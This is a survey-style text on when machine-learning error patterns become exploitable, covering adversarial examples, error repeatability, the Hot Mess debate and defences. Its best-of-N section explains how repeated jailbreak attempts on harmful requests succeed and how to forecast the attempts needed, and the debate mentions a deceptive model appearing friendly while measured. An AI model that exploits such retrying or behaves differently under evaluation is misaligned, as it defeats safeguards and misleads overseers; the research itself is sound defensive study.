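# Exploitability of Systematic Error Patterns in Machine Learning Systems

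## What systematic errors are and when they can be exploited

A systematic error in a machine learning system is a mistake that someone can predict from the input, the group the input belongs to, the direction in which the system tends to err, or what another system does with the same input. Spam filters, face recognition, language models and game-playing programs all make such errors. Usually these errors only make the system less accurate. They become a security problem when an adversary, a person or program that gains from the mistakes, learns the pattern and can trigger the errors. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies this problem, developed in the early 2000s around the contest between spammers and the people building spam filters.

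Suppose two image classifiers are each 95% accurate on a test of ordinary images. The first fails at random, with a 5% chance of error on every run, whatever the image. The second fails on every image that has a small yellow square in the corner, as 5% of ordinary images do, and is right about all the others. If an attacker can paint the square onto any image, an attack on the first classifier still succeeds only 5% of the time, while an attack on the second always succeeds.

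An attacker can still beat the first classifier by trying repeatedly, if attempts are free and one success is enough. After 14 attempts a success is more likely than not, and after 45 the chance is about 90%. But nothing the attacker learns along the way improves the odds of the next attempt, and the owner can limit the damage by capping the number of attempts.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

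Accuracy is an average over whatever inputs the tester collected. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain this using learning theory in *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning. Training and testing both target the expected loss, the size of the mistake averaged over a fixed distribution of inputs, so a model can score well and still be badly wrong on rare inputs. It can even score 100% and fail on inputs that have zero probability under that distribution. An adversary need not draw from the same distribution. The second classifier's error rate is the share of images with a yellow square, which is 5% in the test and 100% when the attacker chooses the images.

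*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) traces the problem to the assumption that data in use will follow the same distribution as data from the design phase. Standard methods such as cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the collected data into training and testing sets, make the same assumption. The proposed remedy is to simulate attacks before deployment and measure how far performance falls. The ranking of two models can change under simulated attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) sketches a hypothetical pair in which the classifier that is more accurate on clean data degrades faster as the attack gets stronger.

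### The error set, and four ways for errors to be non-random

A model's error set is the set of all inputs on which it gives a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calls this set E and measures both the probability that a random input falls inside E and the distance from a given input to the nearest point of E. The distance matters to anyone who can change an input slightly.

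The second classifier always gets the images with the square wrong, while the first has no fixed error set, since it will probably classify an image correctly on the next run even if it gets it wrong on this one. The function e(x), defined as the probability that the model is wrong on input x in a fresh run, describes both cases. For the first classifier, e(x) = 0.05 everywhere. For the second, e(x) = 1 on images with the square and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.05, but the errors are distributed very differently across inputs.

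The simplest regularity is that the same input fails repeatedly. In that case e(x) is near 1 for some inputs and near 0 for others, and an attacker who has seen one failure can reuse it. Errors may also be concentrated in a slice, a group of inputs that share a recognisable feature, such as photographs taken at night. One failure is then evidence about other inputs in the slice, and the attacker can create new inputs that fail.

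Errors can also favor one direction even when the size of each error is unpredictable. A program that buys used cars might misjudge each car's value by an unpredictable amount but overvalue cars by 300 dollars on average. A dealer can't predict what it will pay for a particular car, but can expect it to overpay by about 300,000 dollars across a thousand sales. Errors may also be shared between models. If two classifiers each fail on 5% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail together on about 0.25% of inputs (0.05 × 0.05). If they fail on exactly the same inputs, the figure is 5%, and an attacker can find mistakes using their own model and exploit them in someone else's.

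Errors can have one of these regularities without the others. The car-buying program errs in one direction without repeating the same mistake, and a model can repeat mistakes that no other model shares. So we can't tell much about how dangerous errors are from the word "systematic" unless we know which regularity was measured.

### Errors that repeat without a pattern

Suppose a third classifier gets the same 5% of images wrong every time it is tested, and those images can't be described more briefly than by listing them all. Across images, its mistakes look as haphazard as the first classifier's. These are fixed patternless errors, unlike random errors, which change from run to run. A model that always gives the same output for the same input can make only fixed errors.

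The textbook case is the Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether a key belongs to a stored set. Programs keep one in fast memory to avoid slow lookups on disk. It never misses a stored key, but for a key outside the set it wrongly returns "present" with some small probability ε. Hash functions, which map keys to effectively random positions, determine which keys cause these errors, so nobody can guess one beforehand. *Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* (Bender, Farach-Colton et al., 2017) points out that an adversary can instead try keys until one returns a false "present", then send that key repeatedly, which pushes the error rate towards 1. Each repeat triggers the slow lookup that the filter was meant to prevent.

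Bender and colleagues also define when past errors are useless to an adversary. The adversary may query the filter freely and see every result, and must then name a key outside the set. The filter is adaptive if there is some fixed ε below 1 such that no adversary can name a false positive with probability greater than ε. Their own design, the broom filter, achieves this by lengthening the stored fingerprint (a shortened hash) of the key that caused each mistake, so that the offending query no longer matches it. This requires identifying the stored key responsible. They prove that a filter needs far more space if its only feedback is that it made a mistake. The owner of an image classifier is usually worse off than the owner of either kind of filter, because the slow lookup exposes every false positive without extra work, while a misread photograph may never be noticed.

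Even errors without a pattern can do harm. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, study classifiers that memorise wrong labels. Each training label is flipped with probability η, regardless of the input, and the model then fits the training set perfectly, flipped labels included. Earlier work had found that large networks can do this with little or no loss of accuracy on new data, but it can make them vulnerable to an adversary who slightly alters inputs. Suppose N balls of radius ρ/2 are needed to cover a region of input space. With enough training examples (the number required grows roughly as N log N divided by η), there is a high probability that at least a quarter of the inputs from that region have an error within distance ρ. This is because the wrong labels are scattered so widely that most of the densely populated spots contain one.

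Label flips chosen by a worst-case adversary are not much more harmful than random ones. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, human labellers' mistakes do less harm than random flips at the same rate. The theorem gives poor quantitative estimates, though. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ρ = 0.2, it would need more than 10^784 training images to apply, yet the effect is clear with 50,000. They suspect that properties of particular networks and training methods make the harm worse than the general argument implies.

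### Who is attacking

Biggio and colleagues describe an adversary by its goal, knowledge and capability. They assume it acts rationally given these, so choosing an attack becomes an optimisation problem.

The goal is a quantity that the adversary tries to maximise. It may concern integrity (the share of malicious messages that get through), availability (shutting legitimate users out) or privacy (extracting confidential information), and it may involve one particular email or any email. Knowledge includes the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback the model returns to queries. Capability covers whether the adversary can tamper with the training data or only with inputs to the finished model, how many inputs it controls, and which features it can alter without defeating its own purpose. Malware, for example, must still work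 after it has been disguised. The attacker with the yellow paint only needs to know about the square and be able to change a corner of the image.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, keeps the same three headings. It grades the attacker's knowledge from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, through gray-box to black-box, where the attacker may only be able to submit queries. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the system, since, as Biggio and Roli observe, anyone attacking an animal classifier can infer that it was trained on pictures of animals.

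Researchers have often misjudged what attackers can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed the literature on defences and found that nearly every paper gave the attacker a random starting image and allowed only changes within a tight numerical limit, often on the grounds that the change should be imperceptible. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need an imperceptible change and found none. Someone pirating a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers want to watch the match and will accept a visible change. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. They also tried a crude attack on what was then the best defence for handwritten digits, drawing a line at a random angle across the image, and the model made a mistake after a median of six queries.

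### Errors, vulnerabilities and exploits

In the narrow sense, which Vassilev and colleagues also use, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues prefer a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an ordinary input. The narrow definition has the advantage of distinguishing adversarial examples from what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the adversary submits unaltered, ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong.

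The test set attack illustrates the difference between the three classifiers. For each one, an attacker needs about twenty ordinary images on average to find the first mistake. With the first classifier, the attacker then needs about twenty more images for each further mistake. With the third, the attacker needs only one, because they can resubmit the image that worked. With the second, an attacker who has noticed the square also needs only one, and it can be any image.

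An error is a wrong output. It becomes a vulnerability when an adversary can cause it deliberately, and an exploit is a working method for doing so. Vassilev and colleagues do not cover errors that occur without an adversary. A system may also work safely even when its model is vulnerable. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) gives the example of a car whose vision model reads a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The car may still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic, because it has a rule against crossing blind intersections at speed, or because the driver brakes. But attackers can sometimes defeat several safeguards at once, or find the one component on which all the others depend.

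A pattern of errors is exploitable if a stated adversary, with a stated budget, can expect to gain more from it than it spends. If a success is worth G and an attempt costs c, the first classifier is worth attacking when 0.05 × G exceeds c, meaning G is more than 20 times c. The second is worth attacking when G exceeds c plus the cost of the paint. In two-player zero-sum games, exploitability has a narrower meaning, which is how much more than the value of the game the best possible opponent wins against a fixed strategy.

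The first worked-out case came from spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which Biggio and Roli count as the start of the field, modelled a contest between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter, a program that scores a message by adding up how strongly each word points to spam or to legitimate mail. The spammer can leave the advertisement unchanged and append "good" words, ones typical of honest email, until the total drops below the threshold. In the model, the spammer gained 20 units for each delivered message and lost one for each added word, so a message could take up to 20 extra words. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. A second filter, which predicted the spammer's changes and allowed for them, missed 93. These results assumed that the spammer had complete knowledge of the filter.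 When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, their strategies never stabilised. Spammers overused good words until the filter stopped treating them as good, then dropped them, and the words became good again.

Gilmer and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which property of an error should worry a defender most. In their main text, they argue that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of inputs should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissents in the same paper. He argues that volume is mostly irrelevant and that what matters is whether errors are easy to find, shared between models and highly repeatable. His example is a simple recipe that computes one altered image from each original. The images it can produce occupy zero volume, yet most undefended models will very probably fail on them. The yellow square also supports Goodfellow's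 view, since an error set covering 5% of ordinary images was all the attacker needed.

An adversary's first question is whether the error recurs. If it doesn't, the adversary can only keep trying until it happens again. The spam filter gave the same message the same score every time, so its errors could be repeated at will. The second question is whether the adversary can find the error with the knowledge and queries available. The third is whether the adversary can trigger it by changing the inputs under its control while leaving the payload intact, as when twenty harmless words are added to an advertisement. The last is whether exploiting the error is still worthwhile after the rest of the system has caught what it can and the defender has had a chance to respond.

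## Testing whether an error repeats

The simplest way to find out whether an error repeats is to run the same input again. If a model gets a question wrong on 30 runs out of 30, an adversary who has seen the mistake once can expect to see it again, but if the model gets it wrong on only 3, the adversary has learned only that it sometimes fails there. Testers need to repeat runs for language models, which normally choose each word partly at random, and for classifiers that add noise to their inputs. Such systems have no fixed error set, so testers have to count an attack's success run by run, as *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out. They can then estimate e(x), the probability of a wrong answer on input x.

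### Consistent and varying error

Score each run 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so that the ideal score is 0. If the model gets a question wrong with probability p, its average score on that question is p, and so is its average squared error, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. That error has two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The term p² is the squared bias, the squared distance between the model's average score and the ideal. The term p(1 − p) is the variance, which measures how far individual runs scatter around that average.

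Suppose two models each answer 100 questions with a 10% error rate. Model A always gets the same 10 questions wrong, while Model B gets each question wrong with probability 0.1. On each of the 10 questions A misses, its probability of error is 1, so the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. The other 90 questions add no bias or variance. For B, every question has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error, which is 0 for A and 0.9 for B. A third model, C, gets each of 20 questions wrong half the time and always gets the other 80 right. Its error rate is also 10%, and its error-incoherence is 0.5.

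With this scoring, the repeat rate is one minus the error-incoherence. If we pick one of the model's errors at random, the chance that it fell on a particular question is proportional to that question's p, and the chance that it repeats on the next run is also p. Averaging over questions gives the sum of p² divided by the sum of p, which is the squared bias as a share of the total error. So 100% of A's errors repeat on the next run, compared with 10% of B's and 50% of C's.

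The two measures can diverge when there are several ways to be wrong. For example, a model might always fail a four-option question but pick at random among the three wrong options. The Brier score, which applies squared error to the whole list of options, gives this model a total error of 2, including a variance of 2/3. Its error-incoherence is therefore 1/3, even though it never gets the question right. An attacker can rely on this model completely to give a wrong answer, but not to give a particular one. This is why researchers who study invented names of software packages rerun each prompt ten times and count how often the same name returns.

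With only a few runs, an error can go undetected. A question with p = 0.1 has a 35% chance of producing no error in ten runs, and a 4% chance in thirty. Using few runs also makes errors look more consistent than they are, because the usual formula counts some of the noise in the average as squared bias. For model B, thirty runs per question would give an error-incoherence of about 0.87 instead of 0.9, and ten runs would give 0.81.

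### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. One of them, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), had argued in the blog post that gave the paper its title that smarter entities tend to be less coherent. He based this partly on a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and machines.

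In classical statistics, bias and variance describe what happens when someone trains the same kind of model repeatedly. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one trained model and varied the random seed used to sample its answers. This is also the right comparison for an adversary, who usually faces one finished model. They took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and a set of questions about safety-relevant attitudes such as self-preservation.

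On the multiple-choice tests, they asked the frontier models to give a probability for each option, so that a model could express doubt instead of guessing. The error is then the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. It splits as follows:

average cross-entropy = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The distribution y gives the right answer a probability of 1, f is the model's output on one run, and f̄ is the geometric mean of the outputs over all runs, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Suppose a model answers a two-option question twice, giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 on one run and 0.1 on the other. The average cross-entropy is 1.20. The geometric mean is 0.3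 for both options, which rescales to 0.5 each, so the bias is 0.69 and the variance is 0.51. The error-incoherence is 0.42.

Hägele and colleagues got qualitatively the same results with the Brier score and with a decomposition of right-or-wrong error. They don't compute error-incoherence for the latter. When a model usually gets a question wrong, departing from its usual answer makes it more accurate, so variance has to be subtracted for those questions and added for the others, which makes the ratio meaningless. For SWE-bench, they recorded which unit tests each repair passed and measured how much that list changed over 30 runs.

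Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length across questions, on every task and for every frontier model. Questions that take longer reasoning are also harder, so they also compared samples within each question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Raising the reasoning budget through the provider's settings slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model but Sonnet 4, a much weaker effect than that of length.

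Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest group error-incoherence stayed flat or rose, and the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the minimum of a quadratic function. Larger transformers made smaller errors overall, with bias shrinking faster than variance.

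Some of the variance measured in these experiments may come from errors that anyone who controls the prompt can repeat. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from ten sets of worked examples placed before the question, with three samples for each set. If the model always gets a question wrong after one of those sets and never after the other nine, the question's p is 0.1 and its error-incoherence is 0.9, the same as for model B. But an attacker who reuses the bad set gets the error every time. A tester looking for exploitable errors should therefore hold the whole prompt fixed first, then vary it.

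A blog post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, raises a similar problem with long tasks. A model may fail because an early instruction has lost its influence after thousands of words, because it never looked for a danger it could have found, or because its values are wrong. To test for the first cause, the post proposes repeating the instruction just before the critical decision. If the failure disappears, forgetting was the cause. The post predicts that forgetting explains most of the measured incoherence but reports no experiment. If the prediction is right, errors that look random across runs have a cause that an adversary could learn to trigger.

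### Averaging removes only the varying part

Hägele and colleagues also tested ensembling, or combining several answers to the same question. They drew 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change.

A developer who averages answers gets a more accurate model whose remaining errors are more predictable. A majority vote over five runs cuts model B's error rate from 10% to under 1% but doesn't change model A's. On questions that a model gets wrong more often than not, voting raises the error rate. If there are two options and the model picks the wrong one 60% of the time, a vote over 25 runs is wrong 85% of the time.

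Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, look for signs of this inside a single answer. They distinguish committed failures, in which a model settles early on a wrong line of reasoning, from persistent uncertainty, in which it never settles. They measured how uncertain the model was about each word and trained a simple classifier to predict failure from those measurements, using the first 128 words or word fragments, then the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. If failures are committed, the predictions should be most accurate at some early point and get worse as more text is included. If uncertainty persists, they should be most accurate with the full answer. These expectations held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and test.

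A common way to check a model's answer is to sample several and trust the majority answer. This check misses committed failures, because a model can give the same wrong answer on every run, and the agreement then looks like confidence. Thoria and colleagues' main analysis uses one answer per question, so it detects early commitment but does not measure how often an error repeats. A tester could use it to decide which models to rerun first.

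### What the experiments imply about future failures

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objected first to the word "incoherence", because readers take it to mean muddled thinking while the paper measures only the share of error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, and RobertM saw no reason to find that reassuring. A coauthor of the paper agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

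RobertM also thought the paper overstated its results on model size, since in most experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main settings show a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. But those two are the survey of human opinion and the toy optimiser, and the results from real language models are mixed. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent".

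They disagreed most about extrapolation. Sohl-Dickstein argued that measured trends in small models have often carried over to large ones, and are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. A low-bias system would also be safer, because any unwanted goal it pursued would change from run to run. RobertM had also complained that the paper leaves out deceptive models, and told another commenter that such a model could look erratic but friendly while someone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein holds that deception would show up as bias, because a deceptive model consistently brings about an outcome its makers don't want. But it would show up only if the test included situations in which the model would act on its deception, and multiple-choice science questions don't include any.

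Others offered more mundane explanations for the effect of length. A commenter under RobertM's post called it trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and that nothing makes deliberate misbehaviour increase at the same rate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* addresses the comparison within questions, suggesting that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify more. Longer answers would then vary more because of how the questions are built, whatever model answered them. The experiments don't rule this out.

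Another commenter pointed out that good play is often random. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors perfectly picks each move with probability one third. A test that compared the moves with a fixed target would record high variance, although no opponent can exploit the player. The variation protects the player because each round is played only once and its result counts.

The results on length suggest that a mistake at the end of a long task is less likely to recur in the same form than a mistake on a short question. But every question came from an ordinary benchmark, and an adversary can choose other inputs. Even if a model's errors vary on average, it may still make the same error every time on some inputs.

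### Retrying until an error occurs

High variance does not protect a system when an attacker can easily make many attempts and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1, this chance is 65% in 10 attempts, 90% in 22 and 99% in 44.

Model B is usually a better target than model A for an attacker who needs a failure on one particular question. B will eventually fail on any of the questions if the attacker repeats it enough times, while A always answers ninety of them correctly.

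| | Error rate | Error-incoherence | Questions failed at least once in 10 tries | In 44 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Model B | 10% | 0.9 | 65 | 99 |
| Model C | 10% | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |

A becomes easier to exploit than B when failed attempts are penalised or the attacker needs many successes. If the system locks the attacker out after three attempts, the chance of success against B is 27%. A fraud that works only if the model makes the same mistake five times in a row has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding against B, but always succeeds on A's bad questions. Retrying also requires the attacker to recognise a success. Someone who wants a model to write a forbidden text can check by reading the output, but someone who wants a hospital's system to misread a scan may never find out which attempt worked.

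Testers often run each input too few times to detect this risk. If a model passes 100 runs on an input without an error, its error rate p on that input could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 100 runs about 5% of the time (0.97^100). At 3%, an attacker has better than even odds of triggering the error within 23 tries.

### Estimating the risk of many attempts from a few

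The average error rate isn't enough to predict what happens over many attempts, as the three models show. The prediction depends on how p is distributed across inputs, especially on how many inputs have a p close to zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to estimate that distribution efficiently. They study jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. An automated judge decides whether each attempt succeeded.

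The obvious forecast puts each request's observed success rate, say 2 out of 100, into the retry formula. This fails for requests with no successes so far, because their estimated rate is zero and the formula predicts that they will never succeed. A request with even one success in 100 attempts has a predicted chance above 99.9% of succeeding at least once in 1,000. The forecast share of requests that succeed within 1,000 attempts is therefore close to the share that had already succeeded within 100.

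Feng and colleagues assume instead that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected share of requests still standing after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over that distribution. For large N it is approximately

Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. What matters is α, which describes how thickly the requests crowd near p = 0. With α = 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth of the surviving requests standing. With α = 0.4 they leave about 40%. A small α therefore means that risk grows slowly at large N. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but this is what their formula implies.)

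To apply the method, a tester makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. This treats 0 out of 100 as weak evidence of a small p, where the obvious forecast treats it as proof that p is zero. The most accurate version then starts from the success rate actually observed at n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

predicted success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α

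If 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 84%, rather than the roughly 60% one might expect.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious forecast. In one case, they predicted that attacks would succeed on 89.4% of requests and the obvious forecast gave 77.2%; the actual figure was 92.6%. They can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one example, they predicted 466 attempts to reach 95%, and the true figure was 484. The ranking of attack methods changed with the number of attempts, with one method trailing another on the first attempt but overtaking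 it by the fifteenth.

The method is inherently pessimistic because a Beta distribution assigns no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so the formula predicts that the attack will eventually succeed on every request. That prediction is wrong for a model like A, which has 90 questions that never fail. The fitted values also apply only to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and the judge matters more as N grows. If a judge wrongly reports success on one harmless answer in 1,000, then after 1,000 attempts it will have reported at least one success for 63% of the requests, even if the model never misbehaved. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, changing only the judge lowered the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts from 97.6% to 88.0%.

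### Making answers random as a defence

An attacker benefits when errors repeat, so a defender might add randomness. Many attackers first probe a system to learn what it accepts, and random answers should make what they learn unreliable.

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested this on five small datasets, including phishing websites and the mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. Their defender trained 50 simple classifiers, each on a random half of the features, and chose its answer at random, weighted by their votes. If 80% of the classifiers voted "legitimate", the system answered "legitimate" 80% of the time. When the attacker trusted the answers, this cut the attacker's success rate by 22.9% on average.

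They then let the attacker send each probe five times and keep it only if all five answers were "legitimate". A probe on which the classifiers are evenly split passes that filter 3% of the time, and one with 99% support passes 95% of the time, so the attacker is left with probes that the system reliably accepts. The success rate rose again, by 16.7%, which left it 5.1% from the rate against a comparable system without random answers. The defence did little beyond making the attacker send five times as many queries.

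Recent designers of defences have drawn the same conclusion. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) protects a model from attackers who make small changes to an input and watch whether its score moves in the direction they want. The defence distorts the scores to mislead them. The paper analyses a random version, which returns either a high or a low distorted score for the same input, but rejects it for actual use. An attacker can repeat a query until both scores have appeared, then follow the higher one, which always rises with the true score. If the two scores are equally likely, this takes three queries on average (the paper gives five).

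*ADS-C* (2026) deals with a different threat, a competitor who trains a copy of a classifier on its answers. The defence slightly falsifies the answers, but always in the same way for the same input, because fresh noise would let an attacker retry the input and average the answers. *ADS-C* acknowledges that deliberately flipping some answers creates a persistent set of errors, but argues that nobody can identify the flipped inputs without access to the original model. That holds for someone trying to copy the model, but an attacker who only wants a wrong answer, and who knows the right one from another source, can find a flipped input by checking and then reuse it, as with the false positives of the Bloom filter.

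Randomness also makes a defence harder to test. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that defences meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system should avoid randomness where possible. They found that removing it made robustness easier to evaluate and didn't weaken defences that were truly robust.

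Other studies have found that randomness can make classifiers more robust. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) randomised both the training and the use of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. This made it harder to evade on spam and network-intrusion data. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game and prove that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one performs better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their randomised classifier kept 55% accuracy under a strong attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training, the usual defence, in which a model is trained on attacked images.

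A small example shows how this can be consistent with Sethi and colleagues' result. Suppose an owner has two classifiers, and an attacker can alter an image in two ways, one that fools only the first classifier and one that fools only the second. If the owner always uses the same classifier, the attacker sends the alteration that fools it and succeeds every time. If the owner tosses a coin to choose the classifier for each query, either alteration works half the time, but an attacker who can try three times succeeds at least once with probability 87.5%. If one alteration fooled both classifiers, the coin would make no difference. The theorem is about the average error per attempt, which is the right measure for a defender only when attackers can't easily try again.

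Noise can also help without relying on surprise, by limiting how much small changes to an input can shift a network's output probabilities. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) inject noise into a network for this purpose in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*. Their models reached over 82% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against any change up to a fixed size. Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input, relies on a similar effect.

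Defenders can often keep this benefit without giving random answers. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to draw several sets of noise in advance and answer every query by majority vote over those same sets. With enough sets, the resulting deterministic classifier performs nearly as well under attack as the random one. The vote helps on inputs where the random classifier is right more often than not, but it can't help in the coin-toss case, where the two classifiers disagree.

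A theorem from adaptive data analysis suggests that the opponent's computing power also matters. In this field, an analyst asks many statistical questions about one dataset, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers, and can end up exploiting quirks of the sample much as an attacker exploits a model's errors. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) proves that a system needs substantial internal randomness to answer many more questions than the dataset has records if the analyst has unlimited computing power. A deterministic system can do as well as a random one when the analyst's computing power is realistic.

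## Finding the groups of inputs on which a model fails

When a model's errors concentrate in a slice, a group of inputs that share a feature, an attacker has more than one input to reuse. A slice is easy to check if the data already includes the shared feature. A bank can compare its loan model's error rates by age or postcode with a few lines of code. Photographs and free text rarely come with such records. For example, models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to detect the chest drain that doctors use to treat the condition. They often fail on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal, and the data may not record which X-rays show a drain.

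Slice discovery is the search for hidden groups of inputs on which a model fails. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) formally defined the task and provided a large benchmark and an algorithm that researchers still use as a baseline.

### How Domino finds a slice

Suppose a classifier reports whether a photograph contains a bird. Most of the birds in its training photographs had sky behind them, so it now reports birds in photographs of empty sky, but the tester doesn't know this yet.

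The tester starts with labelled photographs that were not used in training, because a network usually fits its training data so closely that few errors remain to study. The tester then converts each photograph into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have vectors that are close together. For photographs, Domino gets these vectors from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which maps pictures and phrases into the same space.

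Next comes the grouping. Domino assumes that every photograph belongs to one of several hidden slices, and that each slice has its own typical vectors, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. It then looks for the slices that make the data most probable. For a photograph with vector z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, it scores the fit as

Σⱼ P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

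where the sum runs over the slices j. The number γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with appearance. With γ = 0, Domino ignores mistakes and simply groups pictures that look alike. With a very large γ, it lumps together all false reports of a bird, whatever the pictures show. Somewhere in between, a group of empty skies labelled "bird" can emerge.

The tester ranks the groups by error rate and looks for words to describe the worst ones. Domino averages the vectors in a group and subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class, which leaves whatever is unusual about the group. It then picks the phrase whose vector best matches the remainder. Domino doesn't test the description, so the tester still has to collect new photographs that fit it and count the errors on them.

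Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one slice (a group of inputs) on which the model is known to do badly. The data are photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the bad slices by making a subclass rare in training, by correlating the class with another feature (such as birds with sky), or by corrupting the labels of a subclass. Domino, their method for finding slices, identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the slice's correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of slice.

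Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices in a test where every setting contained one. On photographs with slices of the bird-and-sky kind, it also did worse than a crude method that sorts examples only by true and predicted label. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give developers a false sense of security. Failing to find a bad slice is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Grouping by cause, compactness or concept

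Two failures that look alike can have different causes, and two that look different can have the same one. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore group test examples by the training data that shaped the model's answers. They estimate how the model's loss on a test example z would change if someone removed a training example z′ and retrained the model:

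influence of z′ on z = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the loss on that example fastest, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The method compresses this information into a short vector for each example and clusters the vectors. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one of the slices mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that contributed most to these errors all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a snake.

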